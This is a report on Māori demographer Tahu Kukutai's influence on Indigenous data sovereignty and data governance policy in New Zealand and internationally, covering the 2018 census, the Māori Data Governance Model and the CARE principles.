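# Tahu Kukutai's influence on data and AI governance policy

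## Māori data sovereignty and Kukutai's part in it, 2015 to 2019

Tahu Kukutai (born 1971) is a Māori demographer at the University of Waikato in New Zealand. She helped found the study of Indigenous data sovereignty, the claim that Indigenous peoples have rights over data about them. Māori data sovereignty is this claim made by Māori about their own data. Since 2015 it has spread from academic workshops to government guidance, research policy and AI ethics, and Kukutai has been involved in much of that. Almost all of the work is collective, so identifying her own contributions takes some care.

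### From counting people to asking who counts them

Kukutai worked as a journalist before she turned to demography. In 2004, while a doctoral student at Stanford, she published *The Problem of Defining an Ethnic Group for Public Policy*, about which criteria should decide who is Māori for policy purposes and which Māori should benefit from targeted programmes. New Zealand politicians were then arguing over both questions. She went on to study how governments around the world run censuses and classify people by ethnicity. In *Data sovereignty for indigenous peoples* (2016), Kukutai and Taylor reported that more than half of the countries with Indigenous groups do not identify them separately in national statistics. New Zealand, Australia, Canada and the United States do, but tend to reduce the data to two categories, Indigenous and non-Indigenous.

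Kukutai and her co-author John Taylor, an Australian population geographer, distinguished between "populations", which states define for their own purposes, and "peoples", which have their own institutions and collective interests. State definitions may serve well enough for delivering services to citizens, but a national comparison of Māori with everyone else is not much use to an iwi (tribe) that wants to plan for its own members. In *Indigenous Data Sovereignty*, a chapter for data journalists, Kukutai and the Aboriginal sociologist Maggie Walter wrote that governments still decide what to count.

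Changes in the census made the question more pressing. Stats NZ, the national statistics agency, had built a system that links people's records from across government, in preparation for a census drawn from administrative files. People know when they are filling in a census form, but they may not know that an agency has linked their school and hospital records. *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* (Kukutai, 2024) recounts that the 2018 census then missed 16 per cent of the population and nearly a third of Māori, and that Stats NZ used linked records to fill the gaps. Royal Society Te Apārangi's *2025 Te Rangi Hiroa Medal* (2025) page quoted Kukutai on how her two fields fit together. She described one as understanding Māori population change and the other as restoring Māori authority over Māori data.

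### What the claim is

Māori data means digital or digitisable information that is about, from or connected to Māori, including their culture and environment. Māori data sovereignty refers to the inherent rights and interests of Māori in the collection, ownership and use of that data. Māori data governance refers to the principles, structures, legal instruments and policies through which Māori exercise control over that data. These definitions come almost word for word from *Principles of Māori Data Sovereignty* (2018), a brief from Te Mana Raraunga, the Māori Data Sovereignty Network.

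This definition is very broad. It covers hospital records, recordings of elders speaking Māori, and measurements from an ancestral river that include no data about people. Most large government datasets include Māori, so they are at least partly Māori data. Not everyone in the movement wanted equally strong rights over all of it. Maui Hudson, Dickie Farrar and Lesley McLean, writing about the Whakatōhea iwi in the book that Kukutai and Taylor edited, suggested that an iwi might regard only culturally sensitive data as sovereign, with flexible ownership and partly shared jurisdiction over the rest.

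The argument for a right to Māori data sovereignty starts from Te Tiriti o Waitangi, the 1840 treaty between Māori and the British Crown. Te Tiriti upholds Māori authority over taonga (tangible and intangible treasures), which the Crown has a duty to protect. If data is a taonga, Māori authority extends to it. The argument is clearest for whakapapa (genealogy), which includes ancestry and DNA. Māori widely regard whakapapa as sacred, and it remains so when stored in a database.

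It is less clear how far the taonga argument extends beyond genealogy. In the charter on its website, the network Te Mana Raraunga declares that data is a living taonga. Hudson (2018) instead proposed a test in which agencies and iwi together assess whether a dataset comes from a significant source, can support Māori aspirations for their people or land, and has several uses. A spreadsheet of parking fines might count as taonga under the charter but would probably fail Hudson's test. Kukutai was cautious in 2024, writing that data is increasingly seen as a modern taonga and naming the network and the national forum of iwi leaders as sharing that view. She noted in the same article that the Māori language is legally recognised as a taonga and that New Zealand has no Māori data sovereignty law. For data in general, the taonga argument is therefore a claim about what Te Tiriti requires, and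 no statute settles it.

The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, adopted in 2007, is a second basis for the claim. Articles 3 and 4 set out rights to self-determination and self-government. Kukutai, Campbell-Kamariera and colleagues (2023), in *Māori Data Governance Model*, argued that these rights mean little to a people with no authority over information about itself. Kukutai and Taylor had earlier identified Articles 18, 19, 23 and 31 as directly relevant to official statistics. Those articles cover matters such as taking part in decisions, consent and control of cultural heritage. The argument is reasonable, but the Declaration depends on governments to implement it. Canada has passed an act to do so, which First Nations can use to hold their government to account, but New Zealand has not, as Kukutai (2023) pointed out in *Indigenous data sovereignty*.

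### Why local servers and privacy law are not enough

Governments and technology companies already used "data sovereignty" to mean that data is subject to the law of the country where it is stored, so the practical question is where the servers are (data residency). Te Mana Raraunga instead defines Indigenous data sovereignty as making data subject to the laws of the nation it came from, and Māori data sovereignty as making Māori data subject to Māori governance. Moving a government database from Sydney to Auckland would satisfy a residency rule but leave the same officials in charge of it. The 2018 principles include a preference for storage in New Zealand "whenever possible", as a means to Māori control.

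Privacy law protects identifiable individuals, so it can miss harm to groups. If a health agency removes every name and publishes rates of illness and addiction by ethnic group, no individual has a privacy complaint, but the group still has to live with the resulting reputation. Kukutai and Walter use Australia as an example. Walter calls the standard output there "5D data", for difference, disparity, disadvantage, dysfunction and deprivation. They cite a study of all the articles on Aboriginal health in four prominent Australian media outlets, which rated three quarters of them negative, on subjects such as alcohol, child abuse and suicide, and 15 per cent positive. The study measured the tone of coverage and not its effect on readers, so it is evidence of stigma in print but only suggestive about the consequences. Kukutai and Walter saw a more direct route to harm in automated decisions,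 because software that targets problems in which Indigenous people are over-represented will end up targeting Indigenous people.

Consent has a similar gap, because someone who shares their DNA also discloses information about relatives who have not consented. Kukutai, Cassim and colleagues (2023), in *Māori data sovereignty and privacy*, called ordinary privacy protection necessary but insufficient.

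Disagreements between the group and the individual are harder to resolve. The 2018 principles call for a balance, but add that "in some contexts, collective Māori rights will prevail over those of individuals". Kukutai has listed DNA and genomic data, tribal data and traditional knowledge as having a clear collective dimension, but the list does not establish who should settle a dispute between a person and their iwi. Kukutai and Taylor thought it was easier to determine who speaks for the collective in New Zealand than in Australia, since iwi are identifiable bodies with rights established through treaty processes, but they conceded that finding the proper seat of authority needed more thought and political work.

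### The workshop, the book and the network

The ideas behind Māori data sovereignty predate 2015. First Nations in Canada developed their OCAP principles (ownership, control, access and possession) in the 1990s. In New Zealand, Whetu Wereta and Darin Bishop worked on a Māori Statistics Framework within the official statistics system, and Kukutai and her co-authors later credited it with laying the foundations for their own model. West (2025), in *Transforming data ecosystems in Aotearoa New Zealand*, also traces the field to work on research ethics, intellectual property and Indigenous governance.

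In 2015, Indigenous data sovereignty gained a common name and an international network. That July, scholars, Indigenous representatives and officials from Canada, Australia, New Zealand and the United States met in Canberra for a workshop sponsored by the Academy of the Social Sciences in Australia and a research centre at the Australian National University. The papers became *Indigenous Data Sovereignty* (Kukutai and Taylor 2016), which the Royal Society describes as the first scholarly work to develop the concept. Kukutai co-edited the book and co-wrote the first of its sixteen chapters. The sociologist Matthew Snipp explains in the book where the term came from, and the First Nations Information Governance Centre's chapter on OCAP gives the most developed working example. The editors deliberately left legal, ethical, commercial and technological issues for later.

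Two national networks also came out of Canberra: Maiam nayri Wingara in Australia and Te Mana Raraunga, the Māori Data Sovereignty Network. Lowitja Institute's *Taking Control of Our Data* (2024) describes the origins of Maiam nayri Wingara. Te Mana Raraunga first met at Hopuhopu on 19 October 2015 and approved its charter at a second meeting, at Papakura Marae in Auckland, on 5 April 2016. Kukutai was one of many founding members, according to The Spinoff's *Tahu Kukutai, Donna Cormack and Chris Cormack*, and the network drew in more than a hundred researchers, practitioners and entrepreneurs.

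In October 2018 the network issued its six principles.

| Principle | Gloss in the brief | Some of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Rangatiratanga | Authority | Māori control the creation, access, use and reuse of Māori data |
| Whakapapa | Relationships | Records show where data came from, why someone collected it and who took part; categories put Māori needs first |
| Whanaungatanga | Obligations | Agencies balance individual rights with those of the group, and data holders answer to the communities concerned |
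| Kotahitanga | Collective benefit | Data systems benefit Māori, and a Māori workforce grows to run them |
| Manaakitanga | Reciprocity | Free, prior and informed consent comes first; analysts avoid work that stigmatises or blames Māori |
| Kaitiakitanga | Guardianship | Tikanga (Māori custom and rules of right conduct) underpins access and use; Māori decide which data is restricted and which is open |

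A clause under manaakitanga requires stronger governance where consent is "less defined". This matters for government because consent for later uses of administrative data is often unclear. Few people who enrol a child at school, for example, are thinking about later research. The clause therefore shifts the argument from individual permission to who sits on the body that approves new uses.

The brief carries no authors' names. Kukutai belonged to the network that issued it, and that is as far as the document itself goes.

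### CARE, and who wrote it

The best-known principles in the field are international. In 2016 a group of scientists published the FAIR principles, under which research data should be Findable, Accessible, Interoperable and Reusable. All four describe the dataset, so a file of tribal genomes could meet them all without the tribe knowing the file existed. On its *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* page, the Global Indigenous Data Alliance objects that such principles make sharing easier "while ignoring power differentials and historical contexts".

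CARE was the reply, and Carroll, Garba and colleagues (2020), in *The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance*, set out its four parts:

- Collective benefit: data systems should work so that Indigenous peoples gain from them, for instance by using the data to make policy or to evaluate services.
- Authority to control: Indigenous nations should set the rules for governing their data, and take an active part in decisions about data that others hold.
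- Responsibility: those who work with the data should build respectful relationships with the people it came from, and invest in their skills and languages.
- Ethics: Indigenous peoples should be the ones to assess benefits, harms and possible future uses.

The drafters wanted CARE to supplement FAIR, not replace it. They thought existing frameworks covered the technical qualities of data well enough, so they focused on people and purpose. Their slogan was "Be FAIR and CARE". In practice, a data steward would have to ask whether outsiders can find and reuse a file, and whether the community it came from agreed to that and benefits from it.

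Thirteen people drafted the CARE principles at a workshop in Gaborone, Botswana, on 8 November 2018, led by Stephanie Russo Carroll of the University of Arizona and Maui Hudson of Waikato. Kukutai was not one of them, but the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, which lists all thirteen, thanks her among fifteen other named people for "comments, edits, and suggestions". The September 2019 text was released under the name of a Research Data Alliance interest group. The 2020 paper has fourteen authors, and Kukutai is not one of them.

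Kukutai's connection to CARE is indirect. Carroll and colleagues cite her work repeatedly and include the 2018 Māori principles among nine key documents behind CARE. Three of the Gaborone drafters, Hudson, Ray Lovett and Desi Rodriguez-Lonebear, had written chapters for the 2016 book. Kukutai made a similar case as second author of *Indigenous Data Sovereignty* (Rainie, Kukutai and colleagues, 2019), a chapter on what Indigenous claims mean for open data. She was also a founding member of the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, which came out of a workshop in Oñati, Spain, on 11 and 12 July 2019. According to the alliance's *Founding of GIDA* page, Walter and Rodriguez-Lonebear convened the workshop, and participants agreed to endorse and host CARE, eight months after it was drafted.

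### A test of influence

Many people contributed to this work, so Kukutai's influence is easy to overstate. The strongest evidence for it is that she wrote the policy text, as she did with six co-authors for the Māori Data Governance Model. The next strongest is a policy that cites work published under her name, which shows at least that the policy's writers thought her worth naming. A policy that uses wording she helped write, without citing her, is weaker evidence because her co-authors have as good a claim to that wording. The weakest is a policy that only resembles her view, since OCAP predates the 2016 book and someone starting from it could have reached a similar view without reading her.

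The six Māori principles are hard to place on this scale because they are the unsigned work of a network Kukutai helped to found. A policy that borrows them counts, at most, as adopting wording she helped to write, and the network deserves the credit first. CARE ranks lower. If a policy adopts CARE but cites none of Kukutai's work, it is evidence for the influence of Carroll, Hudson and the other drafters. Kukutai commented on their draft, but that is not enough to count the policy as more than a resemblance to her work.

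## How the ideas entered New Zealand government policy, 2019 to 2023

Māori data sovereignty reached government policy largely because a census went wrong.

### The 2018 census

Stats NZ ran the census of 6 March 2018 mainly online, aiming for 70 per cent of people to respond that way, more than double the online share in 2013. That year, only 67 per cent of Māori had internet access at home, compared with 85 per cent of Europeans and others. Stats NZ's *Post-enumeration survey 2018* (2020) adds that there were too few paper forms and far fewer field staff.

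Kukutai raised the alarm before the results were out. On 24 July 2018 Te Mana Raraunga (2018) warned that the census might fail to deliver good Māori and iwi data, and called for Māori governance of Māori data across the entire official statistics system. The statement went out in the network's name, but Kukutai and Cormack (2018), in *Census 2018 and Implications for Māori*, disclosed that the two of them had written most of it. (Donna Cormack is a health researcher at the University of Auckland.)

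The statement suggested a national Māori response rate of around 80 per cent, which proved optimistic. A year later, Te Mana Raraunga (2019) reported that Stats NZ had individual forms from only 68.2 per cent of Māori, compared with 83.3 per cent of the whole population. Te Ao Māori News puts the 2013 Māori rate at 88.5 per cent, while the network's statement puts it at 85.5 per cent.

The final count included many more people than had responded, because Stats NZ found many of the missing people in their 2013 census forms and in birth, health and education records. Nearly one in four Māori records in the finished dataset came from these sources, compared with 8 per cent of European records. The follow-up survey that checks census coverage estimated that the count had missed a net 4.4 per cent of Māori, down from 6.1 per cent in 2013, although changes in method make the two figures hard to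 compare. James Shaw, the minister responsible, said in Scoop's *Population data is better in 2018 Census than previously* that overall coverage was 98.6 per cent, higher than in 2013. The follow-up survey later put it at 97.4 per cent, slightly below the 2013 figure of 97.6 per cent.

Other records and earlier census answers could not make up for the missing iwi data. A birth or school record can establish that someone exists, but it is a poor guide to their iwi. Answers from 2013 were a weak substitute, as Kukutai and Cormack had explained in advance, because people often name different iwi from one census to the next. Stats NZ had also added more than 20 groups to its list of iwi since 2013, and it had no earlier answers for those. In April 2019 it announced that it would not release official iwi counts. Iwi use these counts in negotiations with the Crown, and a government commission had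 relied on the 2001 figures to divide fisheries assets.

In The Spinoff's *Stats NZ won’t release iwi data, and that’s a problem* (2019), Kukutai called the result an "iwi data desert for the next five years". She blamed dependence on the census as the only reliable source and "the lack of iwi control over iwi data". Better fieldwork would have eased the data shortage without giving iwi more control over the data.

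Kukutai and Cormack also worried that if the census missed people of Māori descent, Parliament could lose a Māori seat. The number of Māori seats depends partly on the Māori electoral population, which Stats NZ calculates by multiplying the number of people of Māori descent by the share of Māori voters who have chosen the Māori electoral roll. In 2013 this was 755,598 × 55.7 per cent, or 420,990. They were also concerned about imputation, in which Stats NZ fills in a missing answer with that of a similar person. Using imputation for questions of descent and ethnicity lets a Crown agency determine statistically who is Māori.

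Kukutai was also advising Stats NZ while criticising it. The agency's *Initial Report of the 2018 Census External Data Quality Panel* lists her as a panel member. The panel's remit included problems that might make the data less useful to Māori and iwi as Treaty partners. Newshub's *Only two-thirds of Māori filled out the census* (2019) reported that Liz MacPherson, the Government Statistician, had apologised to Māori and Pacific communities. MacPherson resigned after an independent review of the census found failings.

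### The Mana Ōrite agreements and Te Whata

In late 2018, a few months after the network's statement, Stats NZ promised to design a Treaty-based approach to Māori data governance with the Data Iwi Leaders Group, which deals with the Crown on data for the National Iwi Chairs Forum. This was close to what Kukutai and Cormack had asked for in July, but other people were pressing too. Rahui Papa chairs the group's operational arm, Te Kāhui Raraunga. He recalled in Te Ao Māori News' *Why counting Māori became so important to iwi* (2024) that iwi leaders had considered going to court, or to the Waitangi Tribunal, which hears Māori claims against the Crown, before they decided to negotiate. The prospect of litigation may well have mattered more than the research network's statement.

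The negotiations led to the first Mana Ōrite agreement, which MacPherson and Karen Vercoe, the group's chairperson, signed on 30 October 2019. The cover note to Stats NZ's *Mana Ōrite Relationship Agreement* (2021) explains its central idea, "equal explanatory power". Each side accepts that the other's perspectives, knowledge and world view are equally valid in decisions made under the relationship.

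The Department of Internal Affairs, whose chief executive leads digital policy across government, followed on 22 June 2021. Under its *Mana Ōrite Relationship Agreement* (2021), the iwi leaders offer strategic guidance and "constructive challenge", and the department works in partnership with Māori on digital services. The two sides agree a work programme every year, meet twice a year and review the agreement every three years. The department "may" contribute money, people or tools. The first step in any dispute is face-to-face talks based on tikanga.

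The agreement gives both sides' views equal weight but does not give them an equal vote. The department's chief executive keeps all his statutory functions, and the agreement has no rule for settling disputes when discussion fails.

Credit for influencing both agreements goes to the iwi leaders. In its cover note, Stats NZ credits them with the mātauranga Māori (Māori knowledge) in the first agreement, and the second does not refer to Kukutai's work or to Māori data sovereignty.

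Te Whata, an online data platform that Te Kāhui Raraunga launched in 2020, was a more tangible gain. It holds aggregated census, education, health and social data for more than 100 iwi and related groups. Technicians from the iwi leaders' group worked with Stats NZ's statisticians to estimate the 2018 iwi counts that the agency had been unable to publish, and released the estimates on Te Whata. During the COVID-19 vaccination campaign, the Ministry of Health supplied vaccination figures for very small areas, and Kukutai and colleagues report that iwi used them to choose which streets to visit.

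In 2024 Te Whata became the first platform outside government to release census data, according to RNZ's *What the Census tells us about the Māori population* (2024). Iwi had also run the 2023 census collection in parts of Northland, Gisborne and the eastern Bay of Plenty, where participation reached 92 per cent in one area. That was the best result from a pilot with its own funding, so it is weak evidence of what iwi collection would achieve everywhere. Te Whata and the pilot gave iwi some of the control that, in 2019, Kukutai had complained was missing. Te Kāhui Raraunga designed and runs Te Whata, private consultants built it, and iwi collectives led the pilot collection. There is no evidence in the record that Kukutai took part in either.

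### Two data strategies

Official language changed considerably between Stats NZ's two data strategies. *Data Strategy and Roadmap For New Zealand* (2018) aimed to unlock the value of data for everyone. In it, Stats NZ conceded that Māori had often been treated as stakeholders although they were Treaty partners, and committed to co-design with them. The strategy does not use the term "Māori data sovereignty", and it presents kaitiakitanga (guardianship) as something all New Zealanders would exercise together, which greatly weakens it as a claim to Māori authority.

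Stats NZ's *Government Data Strategy 2021* (2021) went much further. One of its outcomes is that "Māori Data Sovereignty is recognised and understood across the system", and another is that Māori data governance is "embedded in the data system". The mechanisms behind them were thin:

| Outcome | Mechanism | Money | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Māori data sovereignty "recognised and understood" | None specific; a companion outcome is that agencies implement Ngā Tikanga Paihere, a set of guidelines on ethical data use | None stated | None stated |
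| Māori data governance "embedded" | None specific; work on the Māori Data Governance Model was under way separately, under the Mana Ōrite agreement | None stated | None stated |

A committee called the Information Group was to monitor the strategy as a whole. Stats NZ warns on its web page that the accompanying roadmap is out of date. An agency could recognise and understand Māori data sovereignty without giving Māori a say over any dataset. "Embedded" is a stronger word, but the strategy does not define what would count as embedded.

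Stats NZ adapted the strategy's principles partly from its Mana Ōrite agreement, which recognises that "for Māori, data is a taonga". In the strategy this became "for some Māori, Māori data is a taonga", which only notes that some people hold this view and no longer accepts it as a Māori position.

The 2018 strategy has too little in common with Kukutai's work to count as evidence of her influence. The 2021 strategy uses terms she helped to establish but does not cite her, so the terms could equally reflect the influence of her co-authors or the network.

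### The Algorithm Charter, the 2022 Act and cloud storage

In 2020 the government introduced the Algorithm Charter, a voluntary commitment on how agencies use algorithms to make decisions about people. Twenty-seven agencies had signed by 2023. A signatory rates each algorithm by how likely it is to do unintended harm and how serious the harm would be, then reports publicly on any rated moderate or high risk. The Charter's partnership principle commits signatories to embed a te ao Māori (Māori world) perspective in how they develop and use algorithms.

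Kukutai and colleagues welcomed the Charter but doubted that there is a single te ao Māori perspective, and could not see how anyone would check compliance. A review of the Charter's first year by the consultancy Taylor Fry partly supported them, finding that many agencies were unsure how to put the principles into practice. A data ethics advisory group that the government set up in 2019 had not met since October 2020.

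The Data and Statistics Act 2022 has more force because it is law. Section 14 requires the Government Statistician to recognise Māori interests in how the agency collects, manages and uses data, and to help Māori build their own capability to use data. David Clark, the minister, said in Inside Government's *Dragging data into 21st Century* that the Act was the first New Zealand statistics law to recognise the relationship between Māori and the Crown. He also defended the greater use of administrative records under the Act, which Kukutai and Cormack had wanted the public to debate first. Section 14's duty to recognise Māori interests is weaker than a duty to share control, and Kukutai and colleagues concluded that no existing law fully provided for Māori data rights.

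Kukutai's ideas conflicted more directly with the government's Cloud First policy, which required agencies to adopt cloud services. Most agencies had moved at least some data overseas, including Māori data. Kukutai was first author of a 2022 report on the subject for Te Kāhui Raraunga, and she and her colleagues summarised it in the Model. They objected that agencies had moved Māori data overseas without meaningful Māori involvement. They preferred storage in New Zealand, where practicable, but did not think location was enough, because American law can compel a US company to hand over data from a server in Auckland and a global provider's staff abroad can often access it.

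None of these three measures is good evidence of Kukutai's influence. The Charter and the Act resemble parts of her argument, and Cloud First conflicted with it.

### The Māori Data Governance Model

The Model was an attempt to supply the detail these policies lacked. Work began in 2020 with three online and two in-person workshops, where iwi leaders, Māori organisations and data experts met senior officials from 16 agencies. They agreed that iwi and hapū (subtribes) have sovereignty over their own data, and that the system needed Māori leadership, money and probably legislation. Māori participants wanted far more than voluntary principles, and they did not want more advisory committees.

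A working group then took over. Its Māori members did the drafting, and its officials studied what would help or hinder implementation. Te Kāhui Raraunga published the result in 2023, with Kukutai as the first of seven authors. They reviewed other frameworks from New Zealand and abroad, consulted the First Nations Information Governance Centre in Canada, and credited a First Nations model as an inspiration for their eight pillars.

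Kukutai certainly helped write the Model, but some of its main ideas came from the workshops and from Canada. Her authorship is also weaker evidence of her influence on government policy than it might be, because an iwi organisation published the Model and no agency had to follow it.

There are five values, which the authors put in English so that public servants could use them easily:

- Nurture data as a taonga.
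- Be accountable.
- Put iwi-Māori data in iwi-Māori hands.
- Use data for good.
- Decolonise data systems.

The eight pillars contain the practical directives.

| Pillar | Some of what agencies should do |
|---|---|
| Capacities and workforce | Stop analysis that blames Māori or strips out context; help train a Māori data workforce |
| Infrastructure | Share decisions with Māori; favour local, decentralised systems over one large store |
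| Collection | Collect only what is necessary, with the support of at least one Māori collective |
| Protection | Identify datasets that raise questions of group privacy; assess the risks of offshore storage |
| Access, sharing and repatriation | Get Māori permission before making Māori data open; return data to the groups it came from |
| Use and reuse | Seek consent; examine the effects of algorithms on Māori |
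| Quality and system integrity | Keep registers of harm; accept sanctions for misuse, which could include placing data in quarantine |
| Classification | Adopt a Māori-designed system for identifying Māori data and how sensitive it is |

The other seven pillars depend on the last one, because an agency cannot protect or return Māori data until it has identified that data. Kukutai and colleagues left others to build the classification system, but they ruled out exempting datasets in which the proportion of Māori data falls below a threshold.

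On algorithms, they wanted Māori to have at least the right to:

- know whether their data is being used to develop or train an algorithm;
- be free from data practices that are deceptive, manipulative, coercive or discriminatory and cause harm, intended or not;
- question and influence the data practices that affect them, including algorithms used in government decisions.

They also proposed a single public register, in plain language, of government algorithms that might adversely affect Māori. They added that for some problems, doing nothing may be better than a bad intervention. These demands go well beyond the Charter, but a right to "influence" an algorithm does not include a right to stop it. And although they complained that people had few ways to challenge automated decisions, they did not design an appeal process.

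The sixth pillar, on data use and reuse, can be applied to the Equity Index, which the Ministry of Education uses to fund schools. The index scores the average disadvantage of a school's students from 27 variables in linked government records, including contact with youth justice. The relevant value is "use data for good", with avoidance of harm as the minimum. Under the pillar's directive, people and groups must actively agree before an agency uses their data for a new purpose. An official therefore has to say whether the agency has free, prior and informed consent for this particular use. The official also has to say whether anyone has tested and retested the algorithm, and how it will affect Māori.

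Students never opted in to having their data used for the Equity Index. The government assumed that the public would accept the use because it improved school funding. Kukutai and colleagues criticised this and the failure to investigate why the 27 variables are associated with low achievement, but they did not say whether the ministry should abandon the index. Their summary of key actions is also softer than the directive. They wrote that agencies should "aim for" consent and, at minimum, should not share data that people provided on the explicit understanding that it would not be shared. An official could reasonably take different instructions from the two passages.

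The authors' main proposal was a Chief Māori Data Steward, who would settle such questions. The steward would have powers and resources equivalent to those of the Government Chief Data Steward, a role held by the head of Stats NZ, and would also cover digital policy. The job would include monitoring agencies and holding them to account for misuse. The authors thought an independent statutory body might work best. The Public Service Act 2020 already provided one relevant power, which lets a system leader, with a minister's approval, set data standards that chief executives must implement. Without such authority, the authors warned, the Model could become voluntary guidance.

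They did not think reform inside government would be enough, even with a good steward. Iwi and hapū would also need their own data system outside the public sector, and agencies would return data to it as iwi and hapū became able to manage it. In the fullest form of return, agencies would delete their copies and ask permission to use the data again. The authors wanted the Crown to invest in this system but did not estimate its cost. For comparison, they noted that Canada's federal government had allocated CA$73 million to a First Nations data governance strategy in 2020.

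### The foreign ministry's version

The Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade (MFAT) was one agency that used the Model. Its *Māori Data Governance Strategy* (2024) quotes the Model's definition of Māori data governance word for word, including the phrase "to have control over Māori data", and credits Te Kāhui Raraunga. MFAT also stated that Māori retain sovereignty over their taonga, including data, under Te Tiriti, a stronger position than Stats NZ had taken in 2021.

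MFAT changed the definition of Māori data, however. The Model defines it as data "about, from or connected to Māori", while the ministry's detailed definition is data "about, from or of interest to Māori". This might bring in more material, such as trade papers that have no Māori content but matter to Māori exporters. It also requires someone to judge what interests Māori, and day to day that would often be ministry staff.

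The ministry's governance group is meant to ensure "a Māori voice" in decisions and includes an adviser from Te Puni Kōkiri, the government's Māori development ministry. The strategy provides no seat for iwi representatives. Its roadmap covers discovery, planning, implementation and long-term maintenance, but has no dates or budget. The strategy omits the Model's proposals on returning data and on algorithms.

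MFAT's document is the best evidence of Kukutai's influence among the government documents here, because it quotes a work on which she is the first named author. The work is also credited to six co-authors and to Te Kāhui Raraunga, the only name MFAT gives. The ministry adopted the work's definition of Māori control but kept governance of its data within government.

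## Uptake by funders, repositories and AI ethics frameworks, 2019 to 2026

Outside New Zealand's government, CARE spread much further than anything Kukutai wrote herself. The *Māori Data Governance Model*, which she co-wrote, lists four organizations that had affirmed or adopted it: the Research Data Alliance, an international network that promotes data sharing; UNESCO, in its *Recommendation on Open Science* (2021); AIATSIS, an Australian government institute for Indigenous studies, in its research ethics code (2020); and the engineering association IEEE, in a recommended practice (2025).

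Two of the four examples are weaker than they look. The Research Data Alliance's support for CARE came partly from the drafters, since one of its interest groups had released CARE. The IEEE document was still a draft when the Model came out in 2023. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance held consultation webinars on it in April and June that year, according to its *IEEE Provenance* page, and the document did not receive final approval until September 2025.

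| Body | Status of the document | CARE | Kukutai |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO | Recommendation to governments, adopted 23 November 2021 | Named in passages on Indigenous knowledge, infrastructure and training | Not named in those passages |
| AIATSIS | Condition of Australia's main public research grants | Researchers must apply it | Cites another author's chapter in the book she co-edited |
| IEEE | Active recommended practice, published 14 November 2025 | Not in the abstract | Not in the abstract |

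### Open science and its exceptions

UNESCO wants governments to make publicly funded research free to read and reuse. Its passage on Indigenous knowledge mentions CARE only as an example of suitable principles. UNESCO is firmer about infrastructure, which should follow "certain core specifications, notably" FAIR and CARE, and it wants professional data stewards to follow both sets of principles.

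UNESCO's idea of Indigenous authority is narrower than Kukutai's. It recognises a right to govern data on traditional knowledge, lands and resources, and accepts limits on access to "sacred and secret indigenous knowledge". Population statistics, where Kukutai's work began, are in neither category. An iwi that wanted to restrict figures on its members' health would have to rely on a general exception such as privacy or human rights, and privacy law protects groups poorly.

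The phrase "collective benefit" also changes meaning. In CARE, it means benefit to the Indigenous people the data came from, while in UNESCO's list of values for open science it means benefit to humanity as a whole. A tribe that withholds the genome of a medicinal plant may promote collective benefit in CARE's sense while hindering it in UNESCO's. UNESCO says restrictions should be proportionate and justified, but a government could use that test to decide for or against the tribe.

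### Funders

AIATSIS gives Indigenous peoples' rights priority over accessibility where the two conflict. The Australian Research Council and the National Health and Medical Research Council require compliance with its code in their grant agreements, so a grant-holder who ignores CARE could be in breach of contract.

If a researcher with one of these grants studies old hospital records that include Aboriginal patients, the code still applies after the names are removed, because AIATSIS warns against assuming that unidentifiable data carries little or no risk. The researcher should get individual consent wherever possible. If that is impractical, the researcher needs a waiver from an ethics committee with experience of Indigenous research, and some form of Indigenous governance must replace individual consent, such as collective consent or an Indigenous data governance committee. This is firmer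 than the Māori Data Governance Model's summary, in which agencies need only "aim for" consent.

In a footnote to this rule, AIATSIS cites Maggie Walter's chapter in the book that Kukutai edited with John Taylor. Kukutai's name therefore appears beside one of the most practical parts of the code, but as an editor, because the argument is Walter's. AIATSIS cites the Global Indigenous Data Alliance for CARE itself.

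Canada's major research councils have a similar policy, according to *Mana Raraunga*, Royal Society Te Apārangi's guide to data sovereignty. The policy requires researchers to manage data and samples from Indigenous communities on mutually agreed terms.

New Zealand's science ministry funds Tikanga in Technology, which the University of Waikato describes as a programme on Indigenous data in governance, systems and AI. The programme issued the 2023 discussion paper on privacy, with Kukutai as first author, and West's 2025 report. This funding has directly supported Kukutai's work on Māori data governance, but it places no obligations on the holders of other grants.

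### New Zealand's research institutions

The Royal Society Te Apārangi guide credits Kukutai much more than the international bodies do. It quotes her and Donna Cormack twice, once for the phrase "Māori data in Māori hands", and draws on the Model for its definition of Māori data governance. It also covers CARE, the Australian code and the risks of biased algorithms. This is good evidence that she shaped how New Zealand's science academy explains the subject. However, the guide's stated aim is public understanding, and it sets no rules for researchers.

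Kukutai had a more direct role in a 2023 review of New Zealand's research data, sitting on its investigative committee and appearing last of its five authors, after Rogena Sterling and three others. *Data Findability, Governance, and Community Engagement for Māori Research Data Sovereignty* (Brown, West and colleagues, 2026) summarises the review's findings. Researchers were not managing much of their data to the expected standard, and a large part of it was not FAIR. Data about Māori often fell short of both CARE and the Māori frameworks. The review's 20 recommendations included better metadata (information describing a dataset) and infrastructure, and a place for Māori data sovereignty in university systems.

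Kukutai also co-wrote a 2023 communiqué from the Global Indigenous Data Alliance that urged universities to identify the Indigenous data they hold and to pay for communities to govern it. In 2026, Brown and colleagues still described university policies on Indigenous rights in research data as scarce.

Their August 2026 paper is an attempt to fill that gap. It is a conceptual paper, with no survey, audit or case study. The authors apply the six Māori principles of 2018 to research data from its creation to its reuse, return or destruction, and argue that universities need three things:

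- Findability: catalogues that show which Māori data exists, where it came from and on what terms others may use it.
- Governance: clear roles for iwi, hapū or other Māori collectives in deciding about the data. Here the authors rely on the Māori Data Governance Model.
- Community engagement: relationships that last through the whole project and shape its questions, in place of a single consultation.

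Findability, which is also one of the FAIR principles, is the most useful of these because an iwi cannot govern a dataset it does not know exists. CARE's drafters had worried that FAIR made data easier for outsiders to share, and Brown and colleagues want the same catalogues to help Māori find data about themselves.

The paper says that New Zealand's universities "have no idea what data they have" about Māori, which is plausible, but it offers no count to support this. It is also inconsistent about who decides. It describes authority over the data as an inherent Māori right, then says that decisions must be made "in conjunction with Māori". A university could satisfy the second wording with a joint committee in which Māori members are a minority.

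Brown and colleagues cite ten works that Kukutai wrote, co-wrote or co-edited, so her influence on the paper is strong when measured by citations. But two of the five authors work at her university, so the paper is better evidence of her standing within the field than of how far her ideas have spread beyond it.

### Labels and provenance

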